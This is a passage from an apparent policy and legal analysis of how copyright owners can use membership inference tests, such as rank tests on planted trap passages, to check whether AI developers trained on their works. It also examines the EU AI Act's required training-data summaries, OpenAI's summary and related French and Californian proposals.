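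They also criticise the cutoff comparison that Meeus and colleagues used on arXiv papers, because it can support a claim only about texts published just before the cutoff. A developer may have collected a source much earlier, so the recent texts were never in the training data and there is no membership for the test to detect.

Comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts has the same problem as testing a widely quoted novel. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because publishing it changed the text on the rest of the web.

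A random trap avoids these problems if the author uses a rank test. She scores all N candidates, meaning the published trap and its unpublished controls, and ranks them from most to least member-like. If she reports a positive result only when the trap ranks among the top k, then

false positive rate ≤ k / N

With 1,000 candidates and a cutoff at rank 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. However the model ranks the candidates, at most ten can be in the top ten. If the model did not depend on which passage she published, the chance that she randomly chose one of those ten is at most 10 in 1,000. She does not need to know anything about the developer's data or training methods.

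The bound holds only if her choice of trap is truly random and the passage does not influence other pages that the developer might collect. Zhang and colleagues suggest a meaningless hidden string, which few people would read or quote. In court she would also have to show that she did not pick the trap after seeing the scores. She could do this by depositing the full list and the result of the draw with a third party before publication.

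Zhang and colleagues point out that Meeus and colleagues proposed the traps without using a rank test or showing how to bound the false positive rate. The rank test provides that bound, but it does not make a trap easier to detect. Under the assumptions of the illustration, a single trap with an AUC of 0.748 would reach the top 1% only about 8% of the time. An author who tests many models should also expect about one false alarm for every 100 models that did not train on her trap.

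Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that the owner adds before publication. The other is extraction, where a short prompt leads a model to output a long and unusual passage word for word. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Extraction also works for books already in print, but the OpenAI figures suggest it would miss most of the works used for training.

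### Pooling many works

A publisher with a large archive could instead combine weak signals from many documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) on Pythia models, using the random split of the Pile. They divided each document into passages and used existing tests to compute ten scores for each passage. They trained a simple linear model on known members and non-members to merge the ten scores into one, then compared the merged scores for a whole collection with those for known non-members.

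For arXiv papers and the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.53 for a single passage, 0.70 for a paper and 0.94 for a collection of 500 papers. Collections of 500 scored 0.84 for Wikipedia, with a wide margin of error, but only 0.55 for general web pages and 0.50 for GitHub code. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the AUC for arXiv collections fell to 0.72. Combining passages helped only where the AUC for a single passage was slightly better than chance, above roughly 0.51.

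Pooling was far more reliable for fine-tuning data, where sets of 20 questions reached an AUC of 0.99. Puerto and colleagues conclude that membership inference could be strong evidence in such cases, which Zhang and colleagues dispute. But Puerto and colleagues knew which questions were not in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues had already objected that a low error rate on a model with known training data does not carry over to a commercial model.

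A publisher would have to find its own non-members. Puerto and colleagues suggest using material the publisher filtered out of its collection and never released. But rejected articles probably differ from published ones, and pooling would magnify that difference along with any trace of training. A small bias in each passage could produce a nearly perfect score for the collection, even if the developer had used none of it. Randomly chosen traps spread across the archive would avoid this bias.

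An uncooperative developer can also weaken the signal in all tests of this kind by rewording the training data while keeping its meaning, so a negative result cannot clear a company that may have done so. Membership inference is therefore not enough on its own to settle a copyright dispute.

### Using a weak signal to obtain disclosure

A result too weak to prove training might still persuade a judge to let the author's experts examine the data. In the illustration, a single trap raised the probability of training to 48%, just short of the usual civil standard that a claim be more likely true than not. A request for evidence does not have to meet that standard.

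American courts have already ordered developers to produce training data. In Kadrey, the judge allowed a request for additional datasets after finding that the plaintiffs had made a "sufficient factual showing", according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). That showing was about the use of datasets containing copyrighted works, not a statistical test, so it is uncertain how much weight a judge would give a membership score.

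The developer would probably attack the test. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests of the time often flagged non-members that closely resembled a member. They warned that a company could discredit an investigator before a judge or jury by demonstrating such errors. The objection is less damaging at the disclosure stage, because a search of the data would reveal a false alarm, though it would also expose data that developers regard as commercially sensitive. An author with a rank test could at least tell the judge the maximum chance that a model not trained on her trap would have produced the same result.

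## Checking a developer's account of its data under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, copyright holders can learn something about a developer's training data without going to court. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form the summary must take. One of its stated aims is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

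### What providers must publish

The duty applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source models, and to every stage of training. It does not cover material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may omit information if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover it.

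Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has also amended the Act through a law called the AI Omnibus. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the amendments postpone rules for high-risk AI systems and add new prohibitions. Neither change affects the summary.

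The Act's preamble describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The Commission concluded that providers need not list individual works or reveal the exact mix of their sources. They give the size of their text data only as one of three ranges, the largest being over 10 trillion tokens. How much they must disclose about a source depends on its type. The table compares the main requirements with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release.

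| Source | What the template requires | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images and so on), and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, with no version or dates, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the kinds of media | "Other" instead of yes or no; text, images, video and audio |
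| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | No names; data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site, but no domain names |
| Other sources, such as books the provider scanned | A description | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals created |

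Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains, either the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

The 3% rule could leave a large collection of books unnamed. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only the datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. At 112,000 tokens per book, the average in the Gutenberg sample, 300 billion tokens is about 2.7 million books. The developer could cover any smaller collection of books with a general description.

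### What owners can learn from published summaries

OpenAI states in its summary that the training text for GPT-6 Astra included Common Crawl, so a website owner can search that public archive for her pages. But Common Crawl comes in dated versions, and OpenAI does not specify which it used. She also can't find out whether OpenAI's own crawler collected her site, because the company lists categories such as "region-specific portals" where the template asks for domain names. OpenAI also states that it used a US government list of piracy markets "as a signal" when excluding websites, but a novelist can't tell from this whether pirated copies from other sites ended up in the training data.

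Other large developers disclose about as little. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers either, so a site owner would not know which ones to block. The summaries were also hard to find.

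Many summaries also came late. OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from any of six major providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes should have one but don't.

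The tracker also grades the summaries. GPT-6 Astra's received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, received an A and an A+. These grades reflect how well a provider filled in the form, and a provider can score well while disclosing very little. Bria AI received a B+ and an A for a model it described as trained only on licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the template requires relatively little information about such data.

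### Testing a summary against a single work

Meeus and his coauthors developed their membership tests for individual works and traps, so using them to check a summary of datasets and websites extends their research. Meeus, Shilov and de Montjoye did not mention the AI Act in their 2024 comments to Brogan and Ralton, so their general support for transparency is not evidence of a position on the Act or its template.

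An owner should first look for a statement specific enough to test. For example, OpenAI states that its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect. A publisher that blocked GPTBot before it published an article can test that claim. A domain's absence from the developer's summary is much weaker grounds for a test, because a large developer that crawled 50 million domains would have to name only 5 million. It could have used text from any of the other 45 million without contradicting its summary. The European Commission recommends that providers tell owners on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. Answering is voluntary, but a clear "no" would give the owner a better claim to test than the summary does.

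The owner next chooses which works to test. Articles with random traps are best, because the unpublished controls provide a fair comparison. For older works, the summary may help a little. If a provider names a public dataset, the owner can look for her work in it. Finding it there doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, since filters may have removed it, so a membership test could still be useful. Providers must also state when they last collected data, the date needed for the cutoff comparison on arXiv papers. GPT-6 Astra has no single cutoff, however, because OpenAI stopped crawling in about May 2026 but collected some other data as late as August.

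Then the owner has to run the test, which she can't do on many commercial services because they withhold the token probabilities. Some return only the generated text, and others give probabilities only for the tokens that the model itself produces. Apertus and Microsoft's Phi-4 are both free to download, so an owner can test either one. Apertus also has a detailed summary to check the result against, while Phi-4's summary offers little. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Phi-4's summary a D and an F, and noted that Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows privacy law.

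Without token probabilities, an owner can still ask a chatbot about planted facts, as in the Heritage Pie experiment. She needs to make sure it isn't searching the web, where it could find the facts on her site. The distinction between training on a text and retrieving it arises in a case the EU's Court of Justice is considering, brought by the publisher Like Company against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that Google's Gemini chatbot had presumably used the publisher's articles to answer questions. But he found no support for the assumption that Google had trained the underlying models on them, and he considered the questions put to the court about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible.

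### Interpreting the result

Suppose the publisher that blocked GPTBot tests its trap, and the trap ranks third among 1,000 candidates. If the model had not trained on the trap, a rank that high would occur at most 0.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the text reached the training data, but does not show how. Another website may have copied the article, or OpenAI may have obtained it through Common Crawl or a partner. A reader may have pasted it into ChatGPT, since OpenAI states that it may train on user interactions. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on text generated by three earlier models, which could conceivably have passed on fragments of the article.

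The result would therefore contradict a statement that OpenAI did not use the article, but not a statement about how its crawler behaves. The publisher could narrow down how OpenAI obtained the article by showing each crawler a different trap, although anyone who copied the page would also copy its trap.

A negative result is much less informative. The best single trap from CroissantLLM would catch about 8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. It would miss the other 92% of members, while 99% of non-members would also test negative. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of use by

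0.92 / 0.99 ≈ 0.93

If the publisher thought there was an even chance that the developer had used the article, a negative result would lower its estimate only to 48%.

In theory, a set of 25 independent traps would do better. It would detect about 99% of cases in which the developer had trained on all of them, so a negative result would cut the odds that the developer used the articles to roughly a hundredth of what they were. But OpenAI states that it filters and deduplicates public datasets, which could remove traps and leave the articles in place. If there is an even chance that cleaning removed every trap, the set would detect only about half of the cases in which the developer used the articles, and a negative result would halve the odds. A developer could not reasonably cite such a result as proof that its summary is complete.

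### What the AI Office can check

Unlike owners, the AI Office has reportedly been able since August 2026 to demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models, obtain access to a model where necessary, order corrective measures, and have a model withdrawn from the market. In principle, these powers would let it obtain the token probabilities that a commercial service withholds, or examine records of the training data.

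According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will supervise the summaries "without performing a work-by-work assessment" and without checking whether a provider used specific content, such as a particular novel. The office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it leaves disputes about individual works to mediation and the courts.

Anyone can file a complaint with the office, and a missing entry is easier to show than the use of a particular work. A publisher could point out that OpenAI listed categories of websites instead of the domain names requested in the template. A publisher who based a complaint on a membership score would be asking the office for the kind of individual check that the notice rules out. The score would be more useful as supporting evidence, for example if many publishers got positive results for a source that a provider claimed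 to have excluded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating whether the summaries comply with the Act.

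### Alternatives to testing

Owners would rarely need membership inference if developers published a searchable list of the works they used. California already requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, and its legislature has considered AB 412, a bill that would also make them identify the registered copyrighted works they used. In a June 2026 article collected in Techdirt's *ai training*, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that identifying these works is practically impossible, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and owners can register some works without depositing a copy that the public can see.

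Developers could more easily keep records of where their data came from. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, describe systems that log each item's source, collection time and licence or opt-out status, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file. A copyright owner could compare the hash of her own file with the log, though even a small difference in formatting would prevent a match. The source and time would show where and when the developer collected a text. Such records are much harder to create later, so they would be of little help in checking models already on the market.

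An independent auditor could search the training data without making it public, as the news publishers' experts did in the OpenAI litigation. Unlike a membership test, a search can provide real evidence that a developer did not use a work, but only if the developer has kept all its data and hands it over. Even then, as Scharrenberg and Sun point out, a developer that built on someone else's model often cannot prove that a particular work was not used in training. Someone also has to pay for the audit, and the developer has to trust the auditor with commercially sensitive data.

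A legal presumption of use would shift the burden of proof instead. Under a bill from the French senator Laure Darcos, a civil court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). A positive membership test might count as such an indication, but French judges would have to decide. The European Parliament has also called for a rebuttable presumption, in a resolution that does not bind the Commission.

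Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) makes the main objection, that providers would have to prove a negative and would face many more lawsuits. The point about proving a negative is less persuasive when a provider has complete records, because it could search them and the owner has nothing to search. False alarms are a more serious concern if courts accept weak tests. If owners tested 100,000 works that a developer had never used, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1,000 of them, and the developer might have to rebut each claim.

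The technology industry has warned that some models could become unavailable in France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that the industry gave no example. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, prefers the EU's existing opt-out, which lets developers mine works unless the owner has reserved the rights. An opt-out demands less of developers, but owners who opt out still need a way to find out whether developers complied.

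The French Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, but the full Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill the next day. It had also run out of time in June, as Burnod (2026) reported then in *Assemblée nationale*.
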